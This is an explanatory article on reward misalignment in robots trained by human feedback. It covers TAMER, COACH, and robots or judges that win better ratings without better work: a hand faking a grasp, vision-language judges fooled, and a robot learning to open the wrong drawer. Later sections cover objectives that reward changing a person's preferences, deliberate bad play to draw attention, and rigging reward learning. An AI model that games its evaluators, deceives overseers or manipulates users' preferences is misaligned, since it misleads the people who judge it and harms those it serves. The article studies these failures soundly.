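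In the 2015 garden experiment, 17 of the 39 people belonged to a group that tended to reward any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. With a trainer like that, the dog could earn as much per step by pacing back and forth as by completing the route, so it would have little reason to finish even if it were then sent back to the start.

### When improvement earns more than competence

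The calculations so far use a fixed amount of praise for each action, but real trainers also react to how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones.

For the first two runs, the dog behaved in one of three ways. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, a middling dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third run, every dog took the long route. Trainers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50, with these average results:

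| Behaviour on the first two runs | Feedback on the same step in the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Middling | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised a step when it followed bad behaviour and criticised the same step otherwise. (The difference between the middling and good groups was not statistically significant.) Such feedback is policy-dependent, because people judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour.

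The middling step earns a dog −10.8 if it has been good and +9.8 if it has been bad. A reward maximiser that could track its trainer's expectations might therefore gain from a different kind of cycle, in which it relapses and then improves again. This is an inference that MacGlashan and colleagues did not test.

The relapse would also earn blame, though the amount isn't reported. If each bad run earned b points of blame, counting only the first step of a run, two bad runs followed by a middling one would earn 9.8 − 2b. That is positive only if b is below 4.9, which would be very mild blame on a scale that goes down to −50. So a good dog whose praise had faded to nothing would probably lose points by relapsing.

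A dog stuck at middling performance has less to lose by relapsing. If it kept getting −18.3 on each run, it would lose 54.9 points over three runs. It would lose fewer in the relapse cycle as long as b was below about 32. Becoming good might well be better still, but a learner that couldn't manage that could do better by relapsing than by staying middling. These figures are averages across different people, and a trainer who saw the same trick repeatedly would probably stop rewarding it.

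The older man could create the same pattern without meaning to. If he thanks the robot warmly for a decent session after a bad week but says nothing after a month of decent sessions, the robot gets more praise for recovering from a bad week than for being reliable.

### Treating praise as a comment

Myopic learning is the simplest remedy. With γ = 0, the robot ignores future rewards, so it won't enter a loop to collect praise later, and it has less reason to change a person now to make later rewards easier to get. But the trainer has to approve every useful step, because the robot won't take an unrewarded step to reach something better. A myopic robot can also still go in circles if someone praises steps in both directions.

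Eggers and colleagues tried correcting for generosity directly. Their version of TAMER compares the trainer's praise with a separate reward for the task, and randomly turns some praise into blame if the trainer often praises bad moves. It beat ordinary TAMER in a small simulated game when the feedback was too positive. However, it needs an independent measure of success, which the companion robot lacks. A robot with such a measure could also learn from it directly.

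A more fundamental fix is to stop treating praise as something to collect. The learners that succeeded in the 2019 garden experiments used it as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wanted:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

Praise for a step raises the probability that the learner assigns to every target behaviour that includes the step. Once the learner is confident that the step is right, it gains nothing by going back to repeat it, because it isn't trying to maximise total praise. People could teach this kind of learner the whole route, including the last step into the house.

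People seem to interpret punishment similarly when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

But this method can go wrong if it always interprets praise as "correct". In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, people praised the long route when it was an improvement. A learner that took this praise literally would treat the long route as the one they wanted.

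MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to handle this. It interprets feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average long-term value of the learner's current behaviour there. Suppose three actions have long-term values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is about +5 if the robot almost always takes the worst action and about −5 if it almost always takes the best. Once the robot has settled on the best action, that action's advantage is close to zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the robot unlearning it.

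After each piece of feedback f, COACH changes the numbers θ that define its policy π:

Δθ = α f ∇log π(a | s)

The learning rate α scales the change, and the last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH does not plan ahead to collect future praise, because the trainer's feedback is supposed to account for the future already.

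COACH can also handle some overly generous praise. If the trainer adds the same bonus to every action available in a situation, the bonus cancels out on average, and COACH is still mathematically guaranteed to reach a policy that no small change could improve. Extra praise for particular actions doesn't cancel out, so a trainer who can't tell a half-finished repetition from a full one could still teach COACH to accept the half-finished one.

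The dog experiment supports this account only in part. A middling step after middling runs is no better or worse than usual, so its advantage should be near zero, but people gave the step −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog against both what they wanted and what it had been doing.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

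TAMER could unlearn a behaviour because of praise. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later gave it just one. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the praise it would earn by staying still to below its estimate for moving forward, so the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still. The demonstration had one trainer, who was also one of the researchers, so it doesn't show how well COACH works for ordinary users.

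### What robot learning has kept

Researchers still use feedback in both ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how people teach robots to handle objects, covers methods that model the trainer's reward, as TAMER does, and methods that treat feedback as an advantage. It also reports promising results from combining praise and blame with corrections. Unlike a "bad" button, a correction can show the robot what to do instead.

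*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central insight of this research as being that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward. It applies the same point to any training signal that depends on how competent the learner already is.

Even so, maximising a learned model of human approval remains common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first methods similar to the one now used to train language models. In an influential 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues, people compared pairs of short clips of a learner's behaviour. A model learned from their choices to predict rewards, and the learner maximised the predicted rewards.

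Comparing clips avoids the problem of people pressing "good" too often, but it leaves part of the cycle problem unsolved. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, so comparisons can't show whether that 0.2 belongs in the model. In a task that ends at the goal, the extra reward could determine whether the robot finishes or keeps going round. The designer therefore still has to choose how much reward to give for an ordinary step and how much the robot can get after it finishes.

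## Ways a robot can earn better ratings without doing better work

In the maze and the garden, people praised too freely and the learner collected the praise. A robot can also change how much feedback people give, or how generous it is, while its work stays the same or gets worse. In most experiments on this, a designer built the tactic in, so the results show how people respond to it but not whether a robot would discover it by itself. The best-known exception is a simulated robot hand that learned to fake a grasp.

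### Playing badly for attention

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested the popular idea that misbehaviour gets attention. Students trained a TAMER program to play Tetris by pressing one key for good placements and another for bad ones. In one version, the researchers made the program play worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback.

The program kept two running totals, which it updated after each piece:

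a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

The trainer's recent feedback frequency was a/b. The factor of 0.2 gave the program a very short memory. If a trainer who had responded to every piece skipped one, the frequency fell from 1 to 0.2, and skipping a second took it to 0.04. The program then chose at random among five placements, from the best to the worst by its own estimate, and a low frequency made the worse ones more likely.

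The experiment had three conditions:

- 19 people trained a program that always played its best.
- 30 people trained a program that played worse when they went quiet.
- 30 people trained a program that played worse when somebody else went quiet. It followed the feedback record of a matched trainer in the previous group, so its misbehaviour had nothing to do with its own trainer.

Across all trainers, how often they gave feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The misbehaving programs also learned less. When the researchers froze what each program had learned and let it play its best, the programs that had never misbehaved cleared significantly more lines than either of the other groups (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024).

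A possible effect on feedback appeared only among successful trainers, whose programs learned to clear more than ten lines a game. Those whose program reacted to their silence gave somewhat more feedback than those whose program always played its best (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues had a good reason to look at this subset, because a program that plays terribly anyway can't visibly misbehave. But the filter kept 16 of the 19 trainers in the well-behaved group and only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because removing a trainer also removed their match. The people who succeeded in teaching a misbehaving program may have been unusually diligent. This evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that misbehaviour increases feedback.

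Knox and colleagues call the tactic a manipulation of the trainer and add that an agent with this power "should not necessarily use" it. They wrote the rule by hand. TAMER considers only the next reward, so it could not have planned the manipulation. They offer two explanations for the worse play. Bad moves may have taught the program to tell mediocre placements from awful ones, which is of little use in finding the best, or the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

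### Putting a chart above the game

A more open way to get feedback is to show people what the learner needs. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues tried this with 51 people, who trained a Tetris program online for up to a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of how uncertain it was about each placement.

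People trained for longer when they saw either the performance chart or the uncertainty chart. They gave 1.7 times more feedback with the performance chart than with the plain game, and 3.9 times more with the uncertainty chart. But the programs trained with the uncertainty chart played worst, clearing an average of 645 lines a game, compared with 927 for the plain game and 1,242 for the performance chart. Neither chart's average differed significantly from the plain game's, so the ranking could be due to chance.

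The uncertainty formula suggests why more feedback might not have helped. The program compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which it had already received feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, d₂ to the next, and so on. Any feedback on a similar board, right or wrong, shrinks the bar. Li and colleagues suspect that people started pressing keys to shrink it. To check, they took records from people who had seen only the game and added random praise or blame to a quarter of the moves those people had not rated. Programs trained on the altered records played about as badly as those in the uncertainty group.

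If that explanation is right, the trainers were optimizing a proxy, and the chart encouraged them to. Among trainers who saw the uncertainty chart, more empathetic people also trained worse players (r = −0.73), perhaps because they were trying to help. The team checked two dozen correlations, though, so this one may be due to chance.

### A cute face and a poor record

The researchers also chose the feature meant to influence feedback in the cuteness experiment, where people seemed to be more generous to a robot with a cuter face. Eggers and colleagues showed each person both faces on an iPad attached to the same robot. People rated the face meant to be cuter at 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the other at 2.79. But the difference in feedback had a p-value of 0.061 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double that p-value. The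 robot's gripper also broke on the second day, and people tended to give a higher overall rating to whichever robot they saw first.

Because the face was only a picture on a screen, a learning robot could in principle control it. It might learn to widen its eyes just after dropping something. The experiment didn't test this.

The team's remedy for generous trainers, the modified TAMER that randomly flips some praise to blame, has had only a brief test. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The modified version did better, but its score was still below zero after ten rounds. Because the flips are random, they can also turn deserved praise into blame.

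A robot's record also affects the feedback it gets. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards a different hole. The robot headed for the right hole 75% of the time for some participants and 25% of the time for others. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but the researchers had scripted everything the robot did.

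People failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's impending failures, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also needlessly interrupted 9.8% of the placements the competent robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and let its mistakes through. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

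The study also varied whether the arm took a direct path, exaggerated its path to make the destination obvious (legible motion), or started out in a misleading direction. The type of motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged when to step in. With direct or legible motion, people corrected the competent robot about a second earlier than the weak one.

A robot that treats silence as approval would therefore get more undeserved approval if it had a poor record. But performing badly still wouldn't help it avoid corrections, since on these averages people would correct the weak robot about 43 times in 64 placements and the competent one about 20 times.

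Wang and colleagues suggest that designers consider having robots make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose, to reduce needless corrections. The gain would be small, because the competent robot received only about five needless corrections in 64 placements, and each deliberate mistake would probably prompt a correction itself. If it did work, it would be feedback shaping, because the robot would get fewer corrections by lowering people's expectations.

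### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). OpenAI's post about the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

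This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism is simple. The robot tried many movements, people preferred clips in which it seemed to be holding something, and the reward model learned to predict those preferences.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when a partial view makes this kind of behaviour pay. Let G be the true value of what the robot did. The evaluator sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest, so training rewards G_obs, the average value of everything the evaluator thinks might have happened. The overestimation error is

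E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and an empty hand is worth 0. When the hand is in front of the object, the evaluator is 80% sure that the robot is holding it, so the robot earns 0.8 whether it has grasped the object or is just hovering there. If the robot visibly fumbles 40% of its attempts to grasp, trying to grasp earns an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so training favours hovering. A robot that never fumbled would earn 0.8 either way, so hovering earns more in this example only because the robot often fumbles.

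Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes people overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best possible one. They also describe overjustification, in which a robot gives up real value to make a better impression. Suppose a robot that already grasps reliably starts turning each object towards the camera. This removes all doubt but wastes time worth 0.1. The robot's reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while the true value of its work falls from 1 to 0.9.

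If this training leads to a policy worse than the best one, the policy provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that the evaluator doesn't know how the robot usually behaves. An ideal evaluator who knew the robot's policy exactly would get its value right on average without watching. So a person who learns about the hovering trick can stop rewarding it.

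### When software does the judging

Watching every attempt takes a lot of time, so developers increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text, to judge whether a robot succeeded. These models can be fooled in the same way. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that finished with a toy monkey held above a towel rather than clearly placed on it.

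Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar error in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. A simulated arm had to release a cube in a tray while a low camera filmed from the front. When the arm was still holding the cube above the tray's rim, the VLM judge accepted none of 160 attempts as successes. It accepted 148 of 160 when the arm was still holding the cube just below the rim, where the rim can hide the gap under the cube.

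The problem extends beyond one model or camera. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automated judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.77 overall, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts make contact. The judges tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and more reasoning didn't fix this. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

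Mistaking a failed attempt for a success does lasting damage if the robot learns from it, because the attempt enters the training data as an example to imitate, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a judge made far fewer such errors when the researchers accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. But too strict a threshold can hurt performance. In one of Guan and colleagues' stacking tests, a threshold of 0.995 discarded about two-thirds of the real successes, and the robot's final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Adding a second camera angle was more dependable, and it raised success from 75.6% to 94.0% in the setting where the judge had done the most harm.

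The pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their number. Guan and colleagues trained the arm on attempts that a judge had accepted. They then repeated the training with the same number of each kind of mistake in each round, but assigned the mistakes to random attempts. In one setting, the arm left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of final attempts after training with the judge's real mistakes, and in 1.2% after training with the shuffled ones. The effect was clear in four of the eight settings they tried.

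*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can learn a judge's mistakes while getting better at its job. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further. The researchers compared two rewards: a score from Robometer, a model that estimates success from video frames, and the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

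| Change after training | Robometer's score as reward | True outcome as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Wrong drawer | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

The result also held on a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer's score, compared with 10.0% after training on the true outcome. Successes still rose, so a developer who tracked only successes would have missed the problem.

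Nothing hid the drawers from the camera. Robometer could tell that a drawer was opening, but not whether it was the one in the instruction. It gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. When training changes a policy only gently, the share of attempts with a particular outcome c grows if

E[r | c] − E[r] > 0

where E[r | c] is the average reward for that outcome and E[r] is the average for all attempts. The difference is 0.32 for the right drawer and 0.29 for the wrong one, so both become more common. Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer. It only had to score it above the robot's ordinary failures, most of which achieved nothing. Comparisons of this kind correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training.

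### Telling honest requests from feedback shaping

There is nothing wrong with a robot asking for feedback. A robot that shows it is unsure, or moves its hand so that a person can see the object, may get different ratings because the person now knows more. Lang and colleagues' overestimation error suggests a way to separate this honest elicitation from feedback shaping. Compare people's ratings with and without the tactic, and in each case compare them with the ratings the same people would give if they could see everything:

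overrating = max(0, rating given − fully informed rating)

Feedback shaping is any tactic that raises the average overrating across all attempts. If a tactic instead brings ratings closer to the fully informed ones, and the robot's work doesn't suffer, it is honest elicitation. Without the condition about the robot's work, wasting time turning objects towards the camera would count as honest elicitation. The Tetris program that played badly for attention could also qualify, since its trainers may have judged every move correctly.

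The cute face would fail this test if a larger study confirmed the difference, because the face had no effect on the recorded work. The uncertainty chart is harder to classify because, although it was honest, it could still have caused overrating if it led people to praise moves they had no opinion about. Finding out would require checking which moves received the extra feedback, not just how much there was.

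Wrong acceptances are best measured as a share of all attempts, as another experiment by Guan and colleagues shows. They trained the arm only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge had no influence on what the arm learned. Success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among the attempts in which the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor, the judge accepted 50.0%, up from 31.1%, because the cube was below the rim in a larger share of them. These wrong acceptances fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts, but a developer who saw only the rise to 50.0% might think the arm had learned to fool the judge.

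The drawer robot shows the opposite pattern. When it trained on Robometer's score, its average score rose by 0.137, more than the 0.102 rise in its success rate. When it trained on the true outcome, its score rose by 0.062 and its success rate by 0.139.

The test needs a person or instrument that can observe the whole result. For the older man's exercises, a physiotherapist could measure his balance and show him which repetitions he hadn't finished. But even that wouldn't reveal whether the robot had changed what he wants. If months of jokes have made him care less about his balance, he could know all the results and still sincerely rate the jokes highly.

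## When a training objective rewards changing the person

Suppose that months of jokes can turn a man who likes exercise into one who would rather be entertained. Whether a robot would learn to cause this change depends partly on how its training scores it. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, so they treat any improvement in his reactions as progress towards pleasing him, even if the robot has changed what pleases him.

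Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a learner's task, which specifies the possible situations, the actions, how each action changes the situation, and the reward. Their dynamic-reward version adds θ (theta), the person's state of mind. This covers anything that affects how the person would score the robot's behaviour, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each step works like this:

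1. The situation is s and the person's state of mind is θ.
2. The robot takes an action a.
3. The situation becomes s′ and the state of mind becomes θ′, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).
4. Each state of mind the person could be in has its own score for what just happened, R_θ(s, a, s′).

The robot's action can therefore change the man as well as the room. There is also no longer a single correct reward, because the man may score the same joke differently next month than he does today.

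Whether a robot influenced a person depends on how the person would have changed without it, so Carroll and colleagues compare every policy with one of doing nothing. They define an objective as creating an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the person's state of mind develop differently from how it would if the robot did nothing. The size of the incentive is the extra expected reward the robot would get by changing the person.

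### The companion robot in numbers

Suppose the man's reactions to each kind of session are worth this much to the companion robot:

| | Exercise | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| While he is keen on exercise | 3 | 2 |
| Once he is keen on entertainment | 1 | 5 |

He starts out keen on exercise, and would stay that way if left alone, but one entertainment session makes him keen on entertainment for good. (Real tastes presumably don't flip in an afternoon, but this keeps the sums short.)

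A robot that always offers exercise earns 3 every time, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). A robot that always entertains him earns 2 in the first session and 5 in every later one, for a total of 2 + 5γ/(1 − γ). Entertainment wins if

2 + 5γ/(1 − γ) > 3/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 + 3γ > 3, or γ > 1/3.

The influence incentive is the robot's total reward for changing him minus its total for leaving him as he is, which comes to (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0 it is −1, so the robot gets one point less by changing him. At γ = 0.9 the robot gets 47 by changing him and 30 by leaving him as he is, an incentive of 17. At γ = 0.99 the incentive is 197. Programmers usually choose values of γ well above 1/3, the point past which the incentive is positive.

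Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, where the change is predictable and permanent. If the robot's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average it could get without the change, then changing the person is optimal once the robot plans far enough ahead. They add up reward over a fixed number of steps and don't discount later ones. Counted this way, two sessions are enough for the robot to earn more by changing the man, since it gets 2 + 5 = 7 if it entertains him and 3 + 3 = 6 if it doesn't.

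### Which version of the man to please

You could argue that the robot has done nothing wrong, since the man is enjoying himself more. But the total of 47 combines scores from two versions of him. Here is how each version would score the two policies at γ = 0.9:

| | Man keen on exercise | Man keen on entertainment | Whichever he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exercise | 30 | 10 | 30 |
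| Always entertain | 20 | 50 | 47 |

Each version of the man prefers the policy that suits him, so "maximise his preferences" is ambiguous until someone decides which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide. In some situations, each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the robot does almost nothing.

Perhaps the most natural choice is to score each session by the preferences the man has at the time. A robot that adds up his reactions as they come in does this, and so does a programmer who treats his taste as another fact about the situation. This method is shown in the right-hand column of the table, so it rewards the robot for changing him.

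Preferring 47 to 30 also assumes that the earlier and later man use the same scale, so that a 5 from the later one is worth more than a 3 from the earlier one. An example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted here to the companion robot, shows how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose flattery makes the man more generous about everything. Before any flattery, he scores a plain session 5 and a flattering one 0. Just after being flattered, he scores them 25 and 20. He prefers the plain session by 5 points either way. But a robot that always flatters him soon gets 20 a session, while one that never does gets 5, so the objective favours constant flattery even though neither version of him wants it.

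Using the man's initial preferences removes the reward for making him easier to please. In the example, it leads the robot to offer exercise, because 30 is more than 20. But it entrenches whatever he wanted when the robot arrived. If he had just spent a winter indoors and wanted only jokes, the robot would keep telling jokes, and would have a reason to discourage a new interest in exercise. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because a man who has heard nothing but jokes may well ask for more.

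A robot that follows a person's initial preferences can also change that person for the worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows this initial ambition persuades him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he finds that he hates it.

The remaining option is to use his final preferences, on the theory that people judge better in hindsight. This option restrains the robot least. A man who ends up keen on entertainment scores even the first entertainment session at 5, so the robot's total rises to 50 and it loses no reward by changing him. Changing him would be the better choice for the robot at any value of γ, even if there were only one session. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the usual way of training chatbots, where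 people judge a response after reading it. Anything in the response that sways their judgement can raise its score.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot helping a person make soup in the video game *Overcooked*. Doing a job makes the person like it more, and each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. If the person at first likes carrying only plates, a robot that follows current preferences could block the plates until the person gives in and carries onions. A robot that follows initial preferences could block the onions so that the person never comes to like carrying them.

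A better formula can't reliably separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers may describe both. If we swap the labels in the companion robot's reward table, so that the man starts out keen on entertainment and one exercise session permanently converts him to exercise, the influence incentive is still 17 at γ = 0.9, but most people would call this encouragement. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by using identical numbers for a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist and one that nudges a tired woman to work out. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which discusses their framework, concludes that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable.

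### Choosing whom to ask

A robot can also steer what it learns without changing anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that try to maximise a reward function while still learning what it is. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well, so success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

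Suppose a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent, and knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor". If banking offers more reward, a child who maximises reward will ask the mother. The child appears to be learning the goal but has effectively chosen it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable, because the learner's actions change which goal it should expect to end up with.

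Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child now has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the goal.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking simply reveals a fact that was already settled. Formally,

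P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a possible reward function, h is everything the learner has done and seen, and μ is a possible world. The sum runs over all possible worlds. The learner can use its experience to learn which world it is in, but the right reward function depends only on the world.

A training process can be unriggable and still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Its chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50%, so the process is unriggable, but the program can now earn its point by losing on purpose.

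Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated robot on the career problem in a grid of 12 squares. Money was one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduced the robot's reward by 0.1. They compared this robot with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, even if it never asked her.

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the comparison robot went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The ordinary robot first went to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and earned 9.5.

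When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary robot avoided asking them. Until it asked someone, it counted each career as half right, so it took the money and calculated its score as 4.9, when its true score was −0.1. A companion robot could have the same incentive not to ask the man whether he wants to exercise, if it expects him to say yes and gets more reward from telling jokes.

When all combinations of answers were equally likely, the robot asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, but its true average, judged by the mother's answers, was 2.45.

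In a home, the "parents" could be the same man at different times of day. He might ask for jokes after a song and for exercise after a good night's sleep, so a robot can influence his answer by choosing when to ask. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, which is a serious problem for adaptive robots.

### What myopia leaves in place

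A companion robot with γ = 0 compares only the immediate rewards, 3 and 2, and offers exercise. Myopia therefore keeps the robot from planning to change the man, but he can still change by accident.

Suppose the myopic robot explores in one session out of ten by choosing between exercise and entertainment at random. The chance of entertainment is then 5% per session, and after 14 sessions the robot is more likely than not to have entertained him at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). After that, entertainment earns 5 and exercise earns 1. Once the robot's estimates reflect these rewards, it settles on entertainment as the far-sighted robot does, but later and without planning to.

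Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, would call the myopic robot's incentive hidden, meaning that it exists but the robot behaves as if it didn't. They distinguish hiding an incentive from prohibiting the behaviour, and often prefer hiding because they don't want to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

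Hidden incentives can reappear. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner cooperates or defects in each round. A learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. A learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and the ordinary learners almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners played side by side, and at intervals the software replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best performers. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each one still had γ = 0. None of them had to look ahead, because the outer loop copied learners that were already benefiting from their earlier cooperation.

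A company could create the same kind of loop just by keeping the features that sell best. Suppose it tests two myopic versions of the companion robot for 30 daily sessions and keeps the one that gets better reactions. A version that sticks to exercise scores 90, while one that happens to start with entertainment and sticks to it scores 147. The company would keep the second version, which changed its customers, even if nobody there wanted to change them.

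Retraining can have the same effect if the score for each action already includes future reward. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks each video to maximise predicted viewing time for the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as a learner that plans for the whole session, even though it looks myopic because it chooses one video at a time.

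Even a learner with γ = 0 and no outer loop can fail the cooperation test. In three of five runs, Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning program kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It couldn't see its previous move, so it kept one average reward for cooperating and one for defecting. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves followed another, and the delayed point from the earlier move inflated the average for cooperating.

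A fleet of companion robots could make a similar mistake if it pooled scores without tracking each man's tastes. Most sessions of each kind would be with men who were already keen on that activity, and these would score 5 for entertainment and 3 for exercise. The pooled scores would make entertainment look better for everyone, including a new customer who would have scored it 2.

Myopia can also give a system an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets a good reaction now but leaves people disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic system keeps choosing it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly warns that short-sighted training of chatbots could favour instant gratification over people's long-term welfare.

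### Rewarding relief from loneliness

A training objective can score the man's wellbeing instead of his reactions. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation where a person's loneliness drifts over time and repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. One group of learning agents was trained on engagement and another on long-term wellbeing. The engagement group learned policies that gave immediate relief without improving the person's underlying state.

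The researchers built the harm from comfort into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence that comforting lonely people harms them. But if comfort does harm people later, training an agent on engagement won't discourage it from comforting them unless the harm eventually reduces engagement. The researchers could also reward wellbeing directly because it was a variable in their program, whereas a companion robot's designers have no such variable.

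### What a real robot would have to learn

These theorems describe the best policy for a given objective, which a particular robot might not manage to learn. Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's possible reward functions, and how each action changes them, are already known. Armstrong and colleagues similarly assume that the learner knows how its actions affect what it learns, including the relevant probabilities. A robot in someone's home would have to discover these things.

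The companion robot example also makes the man unrealistically easy to change. Suppose it takes n entertainment sessions in a row, each earning 2, before he becomes keen on entertainment. The robot then gains by changing him only if

γⁿ > 1/3

At γ = 0.9, that means ten sessions at most. If it took 100 sessions, γ would have to be above about 0.989.

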